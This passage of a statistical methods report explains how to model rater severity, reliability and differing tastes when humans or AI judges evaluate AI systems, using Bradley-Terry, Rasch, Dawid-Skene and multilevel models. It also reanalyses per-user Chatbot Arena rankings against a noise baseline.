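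Davis and colleagues wrote the rater term as `(vis + 0 | pt | participant)`, where `vis` is the chart type. Unlike `(1 | rater:system)`, this lets the spread between participants differ by chart type and estimates the correlations between types. The label `pt` extends those correlations to the terms for precision and exact answers. This is more flexible, but the number of correlations grows quickly. For the average error alone, four chart types need 6 correlations, while 20 AI systems would need 190.

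Some raters also avoid the ends of the scale, a habit distinct from severity and inconsistency. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish gave each rater their own thresholds and measured this habit by the distance between those thresholds. When thresholds are far apart, very different opinions all receive middling scores. One of the 15 raters stood out clearly, but many of the estimates came from small samples and were probably noisy.

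### Pairwise votes

For votes, each system has a strength s for the average rater, and each rater has a personal deviation u from it:

logit P(rater r chooses A over B) = (s_A + u_rA) − (s_B + u_rB)

If s_A − s_B is 0.4, the average rater chooses A about 60% of the time. A rater with deviations of −0.5 for A and +0.3 for B has a personal gap of −0.4 and chooses A 40% of the time.

To fit this in brms, the analyst makes a column for every system except a reference system. The column contains 1 if that system's answer appeared first, −1 if it appeared second, and 0 if it didn't appear. With A as the reference and B and C as the other systems, the formula is

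```r
first_wins ~ 1 + xB + xC + (1 + xB + xC | rater) +
  (0 + xB + xC | prompt)
```

with `family = bernoulli`, the distribution for outcomes that either happen or don't. The coefficients of `xB` and `xC` are the strengths of B and C relative to A. The same columns inside the rater bracket give each rater's deviations, and inside the prompt bracket they allow some prompts to favour one system for everyone. The `1` captures any general advantage of appearing first, and the `1` in the rater bracket captures one person's habit of picking the first answer.

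The model needs no severity term because severity cancels out of a vote. It also has no separate term for consistency. A careless rater votes almost at random, so the personal strengths for that rater are close together. Personal deviations can therefore represent carelessness as well as dissent.

### Right-or-wrong judgements

When the evaluator knows the answers, the basic model contrasts a rater's ability, a_r, with an item's difficulty, b_i:

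logit P(rater r is right about item i) = a_r − b_i + v_rs

The last term, v_rs, allows a rater to do unusually well or badly on the outputs of system s. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on items with a difficulty of 0. If v_rs is −3.5 for one system, that falls to 18% on its outputs of the same difficulty. The model could not fit the results of Russell and colleagues' Expert 3, who did far worse on o1-pro's articles than on other systems', without a term like this.

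If the task is to tell two kinds of text apart, the analyst can model the answers themselves:

P(rater r says "AI") = Φ(c_r + d_r t_i)

where t_i is 1 for AI texts and 0 for human ones. Then c_r is the z-score of the rater's false-alarm rate, and d_r is exactly d′. In brms, `says_ai ~ is_ai + (is_ai | rater)` with a probit link estimates both for every rater, and partial pooling keeps someone with ten judgements from getting an extreme d′ by luck.

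### Accuracy without reference answers

The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, estimates raters' accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. As Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) explain in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, the model adjusts for each rater's sensitivity (the share of true cases the rater recognises) and specificity (the share of false cases the rater rejects). The model also estimates the correct answers.

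A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose half of a set of answers contain an error, and three raters judge them independently, each equally accurate on both kinds. Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracies of raters 1 and 2. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so doubling their agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives

c₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

The other two pairs give similar equations, and combining all three gives

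(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ c₁₃ / c₂₃.

If rater 1 agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the others agree with each other 52% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04, or 0.64. Rater 1 is therefore right 90% of the time, and the same method gives 60% for the others.

Weighting the raters by these estimates can reverse a majority vote. If rater 1 reports an error and the other two don't, the odds that rater 1 is right are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1.

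The calculation assumes that most raters do better than chance, because the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make rater 1 right only 10% of the time. It also assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If most raters share a bias towards confident answers, the model estimates their accuracy as high because they agree. Hard items can also cause many raters to err together, and Han and colleagues extend the model with effects for an item's difficulty, how well it separates good raters from poor ones, and how easy it is to guess.

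Dawid-Skene also assumes that a correct answer exists. If raters like different metaphors, the model still estimates an accuracy for each rater, but this only measures how well the rater fits the pattern of agreement.

### Raters who differ in reliability and raters who hold different orders

Several recent ranking methods add a term for each rater but still assume one order for everyone. They allow raters to differ only in how reliably they follow it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, multiply the gap between two systems by the rater's "ability", θ_r:

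P(rater r chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ_r(R_A − R_B)))

A rater with a high θ_r nearly always picks the higher-ranked system, and one with a θ_r of zero picks at random. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume instead that a rater makes an informed choice with probability q_r and otherwise flips a coin:

P(rater r chooses A over B) = q_r p_AB + (1 − q_r)/2

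where p_AB is the Bradley-Terry probability shared by all raters.

Suppose most raters give systems A, B and C strengths of 1, 0 and −1, while one dissenter gives them strengths of 0, 1 and −1. The dissenter prefers B to A but agrees that C is worst, and votes many times on each pair, as decisively as the others do. With the majority's strengths held fixed, the dissenter's best-fitting reliability values are θ_r = 0.43 (the majority's is 1) and q_r = 0.49.

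| Choice | Majority | Dissenter's actual votes | Best fit with θ_r | Best fit with q_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 27% | 60% | 61% |
| A over C | 88% | 73% | 70% | 69% |
| B over C | 73% | 88% | 60% | 61% |

Both fits describe an inattentive rater who shares the majority's order but chooses at random about half the time. They wrongly predict that the dissenter usually prefers A to B, and more votes won't correct this because neither equation can represent a swap of just two systems. Personal deviations of −1 for A and +1 for B would reproduce all three percentages.

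A rater with exactly the opposite order, −1, 0 and 1, gets a θ_r of −1. That fits the votes perfectly, but Liu and colleagues call any rater with a negative ability "anomalous" and recommend a warning or exclusion. In the coin-flip model, q_r can't go below zero, so the model predicts an even split on every pair for this rater and gives their votes no weight. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* uses nearly the same equation as am-ELO but allows only positive values, so this rater's value would shrink towards zero.

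Liu and colleagues tested am-ELO on votes from 42 Chatbot Arena raters who had each voted at least 50 times. They altered the votes of up to half of these raters, for example by swapping winners and losers. Am-ELO estimated negative abilities for nearly all the raters whose votes were altered, and its ranking changed much less than the standard method's. Even the strategy called "random" changed every win, turning half into ties and half into losses.

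This is good evidence that am-ELO identifies people who vote against the ranking. It can't show whether they are careless, because a sincere rater with opposite tastes would produce the same votes as a corrupted one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their ability measure mainly captures discrimination and agreement with other raters. They suggest that platforms reward raters in proportion to ability, but this would reward people for agreeing with other raters.

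Reliability-only models make sense when there is a right order. Aczel and colleagues had people compare compressed images with each other and with the original, which should look best. In votes from raters who had not passed screening, their model ranked the original first, but a standard Bradley-Terry model and an older reliability model did not. Some of these raters agreed with the final ranking less than half the time. That probably indicates poor work when the question is image fidelity, but it wouldn't if they were choosing between two metaphors.

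Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, compared both kinds of model by predicting held-out votes. Adding reliability to a pooled Bradley-Terry model improved accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point on any of four datasets. Allowing judges to rank the systems in different orders raised accuracy from 58% to 65% on Chatbot Arena data, from 70% to 76% on MT-Bench and from 62% to 70% on UltraFeedback, but only from 61% to 62% on the fourth. Most of the predictable disagreement among these judges was about which systems were better, and reliability explained very little of it. The judges they name are AI systems, so people may not show the same gain.

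### Rasch models and misfit

Many-facet Rasch models come from educational testing, where examiners mark essays with different severity. Their usual form for scores is

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = m_n − δ_c − λ_r − κ_k

where m_n is the quality of answer n, δ_c is the difficulty of scoring well on criterion c, λ_r is the rater's severity, and κ_k is the threshold for moving up from score k − 1 to k. This version has no rater-by-system effect and, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes, it assumes that all raters are equally consistent. Generalized versions relax the assumption about consistency.

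Raters can differ greatly in severity even when they order answers similarly. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score the same 977 Portuguese essays on a 1,000-point scale. The judges' severity differed by up to 219 points, but their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Taking 200 points off every essay doesn't change a judge's correlation, so the correlations couldn't have shown the difference in severity.

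Adjusting for severity can also change how systems rank. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that their Rasch analysis ordered the summarization systems quite differently from the raw averages, but this new ranking is less convincing than their severity estimates. Some of the change had nothing to do with raters, because a model without rater terms had already moved one system trained on human feedback ahead of a rival. The researchers also fitted each system separately because they could not estimate a joint model, so the systems' scores may not share a common scale.

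When a Rasch model fits badly, analysts keep it and treat the poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept being measured, whereas elsewhere in statistics, analysts usually look for a better model. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied the Rasch approach to nine AI systems that rated the hatefulness of social media comments, using ten questions that researchers had developed with human raters.

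They first checked whether the thresholds rose in order. If the threshold for "strongly agree" is lower than the one for "agree", then "agree" is never the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness, so it doesn't work as a separate step on the scale. The question about violence had badly disordered thresholds even though the AI systems agreed well on it, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.758, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that raters are using a scale as its designers intended.

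Sachdeva and Boudol then added a term for each combination of rater and question, to find questions on which a rater was unusually strict or lenient. Of these 90 terms, 30 differed significantly from zero. Of 126 similar terms for the group that a comment targeted, 82 were significant. An evaluator can replace the target group with the AI system that wrote the answer to get a rater-by-system term. A Rasch analysis can therefore detect whether raters rank systems in different orders, but only if it includes this term.

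Rasch analysts also compute fit statistics for each rater from the residuals. For every judgement they take the difference between the observed score, x, and the score the model expects, E, and compare it with the variance, V, that the model predicts:

outfit = the average of (x − E)² / V

infit = the sum of (x − E)² / the sum of V

Infit and outfit are both about 1 when a rater's judgements vary as much as the model expects. Values well above 1 mean the judgements are less predictable than expected, and values well below 1 mean they are more predictable. Outfit is strongly affected by a few very unexpected judgements, while infit gives more weight to comparisons between closely matched outputs.

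A high outfit value doesn't show why a rater's votes are surprising. Under the majority's strengths, the dissenter who swaps A and B has an expected outfit of about 1.6, and so does a rater with ordinary tastes who flips a coin on half the votes. Their average residuals on each pair differ, however. The dissenter chooses A over B 46 percentage points less often than the model expects, but B over C 15 points more often. The coin-flipper chooses the favourite 12 to 19 points less often than expected on all three pairs. Anyone screening raters with fit statistics should therefore check the residuals by system before removing someone.

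Another common statistic, separation reliability, is the share of variance across the whole set of estimates that isn't measurement error. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses it to check whether ratings distinguish summaries precisely enough. The same calculation on rater-by-system effects would show whether a study has measured differences between raters or mostly noise.

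### When there are many systems

Most datasets would be too small to estimate a separate spread for each of 50 systems and a correlation for every pair. Measured relative to a reference system, the deviations have 49 standard deviations and 1,176 correlations. The `(1 | rater:system)` term avoids this problem by giving all systems the same spread and no correlations, but the model then cannot use a rater's votes on one terse system to estimate that rater's opinion of another.

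Yu and colleagues use a low-rank model, which assumes that raters disagree along only a few dimensions. With one dimension, rater r's strength for system s is

S_rs = γ_r μ_s + U_r V_s

where μ_s is the strength averaged over the panel and γ_r is how strongly the rater follows that average. V_s is the system's position on the dimension of disagreement, which might run from terse to elaborate, and U_r is how much the rater favours one end. For 100 raters and 50 systems, this takes about 300 separate numbers, compared with 4,900 if each rater had an unrelated set of strengths.

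Many combinations of these numbers would give the same S. To make the answer unique, Yu and colleagues set the average γ_r to 1 and the average U_r to 0, and require V to be uncorrelated with μ. Under these rules, a rater can have a low γ_r because they rank the systems in a different order. In a large panel, the dissenter who swaps A and B would have a γ_r of 0.5 and a further deviation of −0.5, 1 and −0.5 for the three systems, despite voting as decisively as anyone else.

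They illustrate the risk of pooling with three answers to a coding task. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert prefers A and two generalists prefer B, so A wins only 31% of the pooled votes against B, and collecting more votes makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Their model still ranks B first in the panel's consensus, but it also shows the expert's different ranking.

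In a harder simulation, six judges were reliable on maths and three on coding, and each cast 4,800 votes. The low-rank model recovered the correct ranking in 48 of 50 runs, compared with 35 for a reliability-only model and none for a pooled one. Few human raters will give that many votes, so the result shows what the method can do with ample data.

A latent-class model suits raters who fall into distinct groups. Each class has its own strengths, and the probability of one rater's votes is

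Σ_c π_c × P(the rater's votes, given the strengths of class c)

where π_c is the share of raters in class c. Suppose 60% of raters belong to a class that picks B over A 30% of the time, and 40% belong to one that picks B 70% of the time. Someone who picks B in 7 votes out of 10 has a 95% chance of belonging to the second class. Ten votes are enough because the model allows only two possible tastes, and if tastes really vary gradually, this certainty is false.

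The analyst usually has to choose the number of classes. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes a method that infers this number from the data. The method groups people who labelled texts for racism into clusters with similar perspectives, and each cluster has its own scale of racism severity.

### Priors and raters with few votes

A Bayesian model needs a starting range, or prior, for the spread between raters. Davis and colleagues used a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.5, which gives more weight to small spreads and makes values above about 1 unlikely. For correlations, they used an LKJ(4) prior, which gives more weight to values near zero.

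The prior on the spread of raters' personal gaps also implies a prior on the share of raters who reverse the average ranking. Suppose the average rater chooses A over B 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41 on the logit scale. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 has a median spread of 0.34, and at that spread 11% of raters prefer B. With a scale of 1, the median spread is 0.67 and 27% prefer B. Both priors are reasonable, so an analyst with little data should fit the model with each and report whether the conclusion changes.

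A multilevel model can't precisely estimate how much raters differ from only a few of them. Even if an evaluator knew three raters' personal gaps exactly, a 95% confidence interval for the spread in the population would run from about half to six times the spread among those three, so more votes from the same people couldn't narrow it. With 20 raters, the interval would run from 0.76 to 1.46 times the observed spread.

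In the Bradley-Terry formula, an LKJ prior that favours zero correlation can make the results depend on the choice of reference system when votes are scarce. If raters' deviations for A, B and C are uncorrelated and equally variable, their deviations for B and C relative to A still have a correlation of 0.5, because both include the deviation for A. The prior pulls this correlation, which the coding created, towards zero.

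A multilevel model can include raters with few votes. They help estimate the average and, if they voted more than once, the spread among raters, while partial pooling keeps their own estimates close to the average. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) uses a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model in this way, to smooth expert labels without erasing differences between the experts. Liu and colleagues instead dropped everyone with fewer than 50 votes, which cut the dataset from 33,000 conversations to 4,321 and left 42 raters out of about 13,000 internet addresses.

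Fitting a separate model to each rater gives much less stable results. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked systems separately for 115 Chatbot Arena users. Those rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.04 using Bradley-Terry and 0.43 using Elo. The users' tastes were the same in both calculations, so neither figure reliably measures how much those tastes differ.

A rater's consistency is harder to estimate than the rater-by-system effect because it depends on the scatter of the rater's judgements as well as their average. Aczel and colleagues found that their model needed several raters, and several comparisons from each, to distinguish good raters from poor ones. When most raters have given only a few judgements, it is safer to leave out the `disc` line and assume that all raters are equally consistent.

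### Checking the fit

The first check is whether the fitting procedure has converged. brms runs several independent searches, called chains, and reports a number called R-hat, which is close to 1 when the chains give similar results. Davis and colleagues ran 20 chains, and every R-hat was at most 1.01. In reliability-only models, two opposite rankings can fit equally well, because reversing the ranking and the sign of every rater's ability leaves the predictions unchanged. When Liu and colleagues ran am-ELO five times without a rule to prevent this, two runs gave one order and three gave its reverse. They fixed this by making the abilities add up to 1, which assumes that most raters vote responsibly.

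A model can converge and still describe the raters badly. A posterior predictive check, the comparison of simulated and real data that Davis and colleagues used, can reveal a bad fit. It should focus on differences between raters. If every rater had a 60% chance of choosing A and cast 100 votes, chance alone would give their observed shares a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. If the real figure is 9 points, a model without personal deviations will fail the check. A model with them should reproduce the 9 points, but it may still fail if the real shares form two separate clusters and the simulated ones form a single hump. In that case, a latent-class model would be worth trying.

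Residuals can reveal terms missing from the model. If a rater scores the same answers higher than the model predicts on both accuracy and coherence, a general good impression may be influencing both scores. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and Sunkavalli measures it by the correlation between residuals on different criteria. An analyst who finds this correlation should add a term for each rater's overall reaction to each answer, because four scores influenced by the same impression aren't independent evidence.

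The most direct way to choose between models is to compare their predictions of held-out votes, as Yu and colleagues did. The analyst holds out some of each rater's votes and fits three models to the rest: a pooled model, a reliability-only model and one with personal deviations. It is best to hold out all the votes on certain prompts. Otherwise a model may predict well because it has learned which answers to those prompts were good, not because it has learned anything about a rater's taste.

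According to NIST's *New Report* (2026), a guide from the US standards agency to analysing benchmark results, multilevel models need more assumptions than simple averages but give evaluators some ways to check them. Averaging raters' scores also involves assumptions, such as equally severe raters or a balanced assignment of raters to systems, and evaluators cannot tell from the average alone when these are false.

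## Separating real departures from sampling noise

If an analyst ranks the systems separately for each rater, most of the rankings will differ from the aggregate even when all the raters have the same taste, because each ranking depends on a limited number of votes. To show that raters disagree, the analyst has to show that the rankings differ more than they would by chance.

### Separate rankings for 115 Arena users

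In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan concluded that Arena's aggregate ranking fails most individual users. They used a dataset from LMSYS, the group that started Chatbot Arena. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), the dataset contains 33,000 conversations with 20 systems, collected from April to June 2023.

The researchers kept the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times. These users each wrote between 25 and 380 different prompts, with an average of 59. The researchers ranked the systems for each user with both Bradley-Terry and Elo. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between each personal ranking and the global one, leaving out systems the user had never judged. This correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

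| | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the global ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 0.39 to 0.48 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Range across users | −0.32 to 0.90 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Users with a correlation below 0.5 | 80 of 115 | 108 of 115 |
| Users whose correlation differs significantly from zero | 42.6% | 9.6% |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a system. They consider Bradley-Terry more sensitive than Elo and suspect that even the Elo figure understates how much users differ.

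Their significance tests compare the correlations with zero, the value expected if a user's votes have nothing to do with the global order. The mean was clearly above zero for Elo (p < 10⁻¹⁹) but not for Bradley-Terry (p = 0.165). These tests can't show whether users disagree with the global order more than they would appear to by chance. Testing that requires knowing what correlation to expect if every user had the same taste.

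### The correlation to expect from identical tastes

Each vote involves two systems, so 59 votes give 118 appearances, or about six for each of the 20 systems. By comparison, Davis and colleagues had 300 answers from each person on each chart type. A strength estimated from n evenly matched votes has a standard error of about

1/√(0.25n),

which is 0.82 logits for six votes.

The systems' true strengths differ by less than that. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) lists Arena's ratings of 20 systems for almost the same period, from 1227 for GPT-4 down to 826 for LLaMA-13B. Their standard deviation is about 112 points, or about 0.65 logits, since 400 points on this scale equal 2.30 logits.

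If every user shares these strengths, the expected correlation between one user's estimates and the true values is

0.65 / √(0.65² + 0.82²) = 0.62,

or about 0.60 as a Spearman correlation. The same calculation for other numbers of votes gives:

| Votes by the user | Appearances per system | Standard error (logits) | Expected correlation if tastes are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 1.26 | 0.44 |
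| 59 | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 150 | 15 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| 380 | 38 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

These correlations are this report's own estimates, not results from *Personalized Benchmarking*, and they are probably a little high. Ties and uneven matches provide less information about strength than the formula assumes. A few heavy voters also raise the mean of 59 votes, so most of the 115 users probably cast fewer. A realistic average correlation for users with identical tastes is between 0.45 and 0.60. The average should be similar for Elo, because after six games a rating is roughly its starting value plus 16 points for each win and minus 16 for each loss.

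The observed Elo correlation of 0.43 is therefore at or below the bottom of the range expected from users who agree completely. How much real disagreement this leaves depends heavily on the baseline, which is the correlation that identical tastes would give. With a baseline of 0.45, personal deviations with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits per system would bring the correlation down to 0.43. With a baseline of 0.60, the standard deviation would have to be about 1 logit, which is larger than the differences between the systems. The correlation is consistent with either mild or very large differences in taste.

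It is also unsurprising that fewer than half of users had a significant Elo correlation. With 20 systems, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level. A user with ordinary tastes and an expected correlation of 0.55 would fall below that threshold about a quarter of the time.

### Why Elo and Bradley-Terry disagreed

The Bradley-Terry correlation of 0.04 is much lower than noise should make it. Differences in taste probably don't explain it, since the same users' votes gave a correlation of 0.43 under Elo. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Elo figure reflects "smoothing toward the aggregate". But each user's Elo ratings started equal and changed only with that user's own votes, so any resemblance to the aggregate order must come from those votes.

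The two methods give almost the same rankings when votes are plentiful, as Chiang and colleagues found with more than 130,000 votes when Arena switched from one to the other. The rankings diverge when votes are scarce, partly because Bradley-Terry estimates can become infinite. If a system wins all its comparisons, raising its estimated strength always makes the recorded votes more probable, so no finite estimate is best.

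If users shared the strengths above, one or two of the 20 systems would typically win or lose all six of their comparisons. For a user with 25 votes, about eight systems would win or lose every comparison. Bradley-Terry would place a system that won its only comparison above one that won eight out of ten. Elo would reverse that order, giving the first system 1016 points and the second roughly 1080, because each vote moves a rating by only a limited amount.

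Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain that all the estimates are finite only if the systems cannot be split into two groups where one group won every comparison between them. If no chain of wins connects two systems in either direction, their relative order is arbitrary. For example, a user who has only preferred A to B and C to D has given no information about how A compares with C. Standard fitting programs search for the best values step by step and may never settle in these cases, so the reported strengths depend partly on when the program stops.

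Infinite estimates alone probably don't explain a correlation as low as 0.04, since a system that wins all its comparisons is more likely than not to be good. A software problem may have contributed. Gârbacea and colleagues used code released by Arena's developers, which was written to rank systems from everyone's votes. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces Arena-style code that skips any pair of systems with a missing win count. If one user's small set of votes left many counts missing, such code would discard real votes. It is unknown whether this happened.

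The code also puts no penalty on extreme strengths, which can make the results unstable even with a lot of data. In the forum thread *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, the user eduagarcia asked why recalculated Arena ratings didn't match the published ones. An Arena developer replied that the data and settings were identical, and attributed the mismatch to numerical error in the fit to 511,252 votes.

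*Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* notes that a penalty on large strengths would make every estimate finite. A Bayesian prior would do the same. A multilevel model goes further by pulling a rater's strengths towards the average rater's instead of towards equality.

### The prediction model

Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each user's ratings of the systems from the topics and style of the user's prompts. Success would be evidence that the differences aren't just noise. They trained neural networks on 97 users and tested them on the other 18. Predicting the average rating for everyone gave a mean error of 0.688 standard deviations for Elo and 0.510 for Bradley-Terry. The networks reduced both to 0.450.

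These improvements are probably overstated. The researchers chose the network designs with the lowest error on the 18 validation users, then reported that same error. A search over many designs will favour some that happen to suit those users. The risk is high here because each user has 778 input numbers and the networks had only 97 users to learn from. A fair test would need a third group of users, kept out of both training and the choice of design.

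The baseline errors also suggest that some Bradley-Terry estimates may have diverged. If ratings followed a normal distribution, predicting the mean would give an average absolute error of about 0.8 standard deviations. A baseline error of 0.510 could arise if a few enormous values inflated the standard deviation, making most other differences look small.

### Simulating raters who agree

A more reliable way to find the expected correlation is to simulate raters with identical tastes and run the same analysis on them. Unlike the formula, this accounts for ties, uneven matches, infinite estimates and the software itself. The procedure for the Arena data would be:

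1. Fit one set of strengths to everyone's votes, including a probability of a tie.
2. Keep each user's actual list of comparisons, but replace the votes with random ones drawn from the shared strengths.
3. Rank the systems for each simulated user with the original code and exclusions, and average the correlations with the global ranking.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times to see how much the average varies by chance.

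If the simulated Elo averages mostly fell between 0.41 and 0.47, for example, the observed 0.43 would be no evidence of disagreement. If they mostly fell between 0.53 and 0.59, 0.43 would be strong evidence that the users' votes don't all reflect the same model strengths. The low Bradley-Terry correlation would be due to the method if simulated users who agree completely also produced a correlation near 0.04.

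Even if Arena users disagreed more than in the simulation, that wouldn't prove they have different tastes, because they write their own prompts and the extra disagreement could come from differences in topic.

### Comparing two halves of a rater's votes

If a rater's unusual ranking reflects a lasting preference, it should reappear in that rater's other votes. A split-half test checks this by randomly splitting each rater's votes in half, estimating the systems' strengths from each half, and correlating the two sets of estimates.

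The two halves of a rater's ratings will agree to some extent if everyone likes the same systems, so a positive correlation between them isn't enough to show that the rater's preferences are distinct. The analyst should also correlate halves from different raters. If a rater's two halves agree no better than halves from two different people, there is no sign of personal taste.

Suppose each user casts 59 votes, with the same spread of system strengths as before. If tastes are identical, the expected correlation between two halves is about 0.24, whether they come from the same person or different people. If personal deviations have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits per system, the correlation is about 0.33 for the same person and 0.21 for different people. The average over 115 users would have a standard error of about 0.02, so this difference should be easy to detect. The Arena votes may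 therefore be enough to estimate how much users differ on average, even though they provide little information about any one user.

The analyst can also estimate how much of the variation in personal deviations is real. The first step is to subtract the global strengths from both halves, so that only the deviations remain. If the halves then have a correlation of r, the reliability of the full set of votes is

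2r / (1 + r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. In the example, r is about 0.16 and the reliability is 0.27, so 73% of the variation in users' estimated deviations would be noise.

How the analyst splits the votes affects what the test measures. Two random halves may both contain votes from the same afternoon, when the user was working on one project. Comparing earlier votes with later ones is a stricter test of a lasting preference. Chow and colleagues similarly tested people on AI faces twice, a week apart.

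### Predicting votes the model hasn't seen

Yu and colleagues chose between models by testing how well each predicted held-out votes. The same test can detect real differences between raters. If raters have lasting differences in taste, a multilevel model with rater-by-system effects should predict held-out votes better than one without them.

Log-loss is a sensitive measure. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the rater made. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.693. Suppose half of raters choose A over B 60% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time. A model that doesn't distinguish between raters predicts 50% for everyone, while one that predicts the correct probability for each rater has a log-loss of 0.673. The gain is only 0.02, even though the two groups rank the systems in opposite orders. Detecting it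 takes at least 400 held-out votes, and more in practice because the model has to estimate each rater's taste.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) used log-loss to measure how well rankings fitted the votes of Arena users. Separate rankings for different languages fitted much better than the global ranking did. This suggests that some of the apparent noise in the votes comes from groups with conflicting preferences, although it doesn't show how much people differ within a language. Such comparisons are most convincing on held-out votes, because adding rankings can't worsen the best possible fit to the votes used to estimate them.

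The uncertainty of the comparison should reflect the number of raters as well as the number of votes, since one prolific rater with unusual tastes could produce most of the gain. Even if the more complex model doesn't predict better, raters may still differ, because there may be too few votes per person to learn how.

### Testing whether everyone prefers the same system

The tests so far measure whether raters differ, but raters can differ and still rank outputs in the same order, as when one slightly prefers A to B and another strongly prefers A. Psychologists have developed a test for whether everyone's effect has the same sign, which here would mean that every rater prefers the same output. Rouder and Haaf (2021), in *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, call differences in sign qualitative and differences only in size quantitative.

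Let θ_r be rater r's true preference for A over B. The test compares three models:

- In the unconstrained model, θ_r follows a normal distribution, so some raters may prefer B.
- In the positive model, θ_r varies but is above zero for everyone.
- In the common-effect model, θ_r is the same for everyone.

The comparison uses Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than under another. To compare the positive model with the unconstrained one, the analyst can draw many sets of rater effects from the unconstrained model before and after fitting it to the data. If every rater's effect is positive in 2% of the earlier draws and 12% of the later ones, the Bayes factor is 6 in favour of the positive model.

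Rouder and Haaf applied this to the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word. They are usually slower when the word names a different colour. In one dataset of 121 people, nine had the opposite result. These reversals were probably noise, though an analyst who counted them would report that 7% of people reverse the effect. The Bayes factor for the positive model over the unconstrained one was about 6 to 1, and 4.7 to 1 under different prior assumptions.

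Another experiment, in which 58 people judged whether a pattern tilted left or right, gave the opposite answer. On average they responded 85 milliseconds faster to slight right tilts, but the data favoured the unconstrained model over the positive one by about 1,700 to 1, which is overwhelming evidence that some people are faster with left tilts. Yet under the model, only six of the 58 had a better than even chance of being among them, and only one reached odds of 10 to 1, so an analyst can be nearly certain that such people exist without being able to identify most of them.

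Haaf and Rouder (2018) explain in *Some do and some don't?* that classifying people one at a time exaggerates how much they differ. Even if everyone has a positive effect, noise will make some people's results look negative and others' look like zero. Haaf and Rouder also developed a model in which some people have a positive effect and others have exactly none. This model could be useful for studying ratings of AI outputs, because some raters may have no preference between two systems.

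To use the test on AI systems, an analyst would choose a few important pairs in advance, since 20 systems form 190 pairs. The original models are often criticized for assuming normally distributed data. *A note on the normality assumption for Bayesian models of constraint* (Faulkenberry, 2021) examines this criticism for response times. Pairwise votes need a logistic version of the models. Rouder and Haaf expect reversals in matters of taste, such as whether people like their iced tea sweetened, so the test is more informative when a universal preference is plausible, for example between a current system and a much older one. The test doesn't measure how common reversals are, because a few clear dissenters could be enough to reject the positive model.

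### Identifying individual dissenters

To identify individual dissenters, an analyst can use each rater's posterior probability of a reversal, which is the share of draws from the fitted model in which the rater's order of A and B is the opposite of the aggregate order. With many raters, some will look like dissenters by chance. If an analyst ran a separate 5% significance test for each of 115 raters on each of 190 pairs, about 1,100 of the 21,850 results would be false alarms even if all the raters had identical tastes.

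A multilevel model reduces this problem by estimating how much preferences vary across all raters and using that estimate to interpret each rater's votes. Suppose the average rater prefers A by 0.4 logits, and one rater chooses B in 14 of 20 votes. If raters' preferences have a standard deviation of only 0.2 logits around that average, the probability that this rater really prefers B is about 14%. With a standard deviation of 1 logit, the probability rises to about 93% for the same votes.

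The probabilities can also be used to estimate how many mistakes to expect. If an analyst flags 20 raters who each have a 95% probability of a reversal, about one will be a false alarm. The analyst can estimate the total number of dissenters by adding up the probabilities for all raters, flagged or not. If 100 raters each have a 20% probability of a reversal, about 20 of them are dissenters, although the analyst can't tell which ones. These estimates depend on the model describing the crowd reasonably well.

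### When pooling hides real dissenters

Partial pooling protects against false alarms, but it can make raters look more alike than they are, so counting reversals among the pooled estimates usually gives too low a number. Suppose raters' true gaps have a mean of 0.4 logits and a standard deviation of 0.4, so 16% of raters really prefer B. If the noise in each rater's own estimate has a standard deviation of 0.6, then 29% of the raw estimates show a reversal, but only about 4% of the pooled estimates do. Averaging the raters' posterior probabilities of preferring B gives the correct 16%, provided the model is correct.

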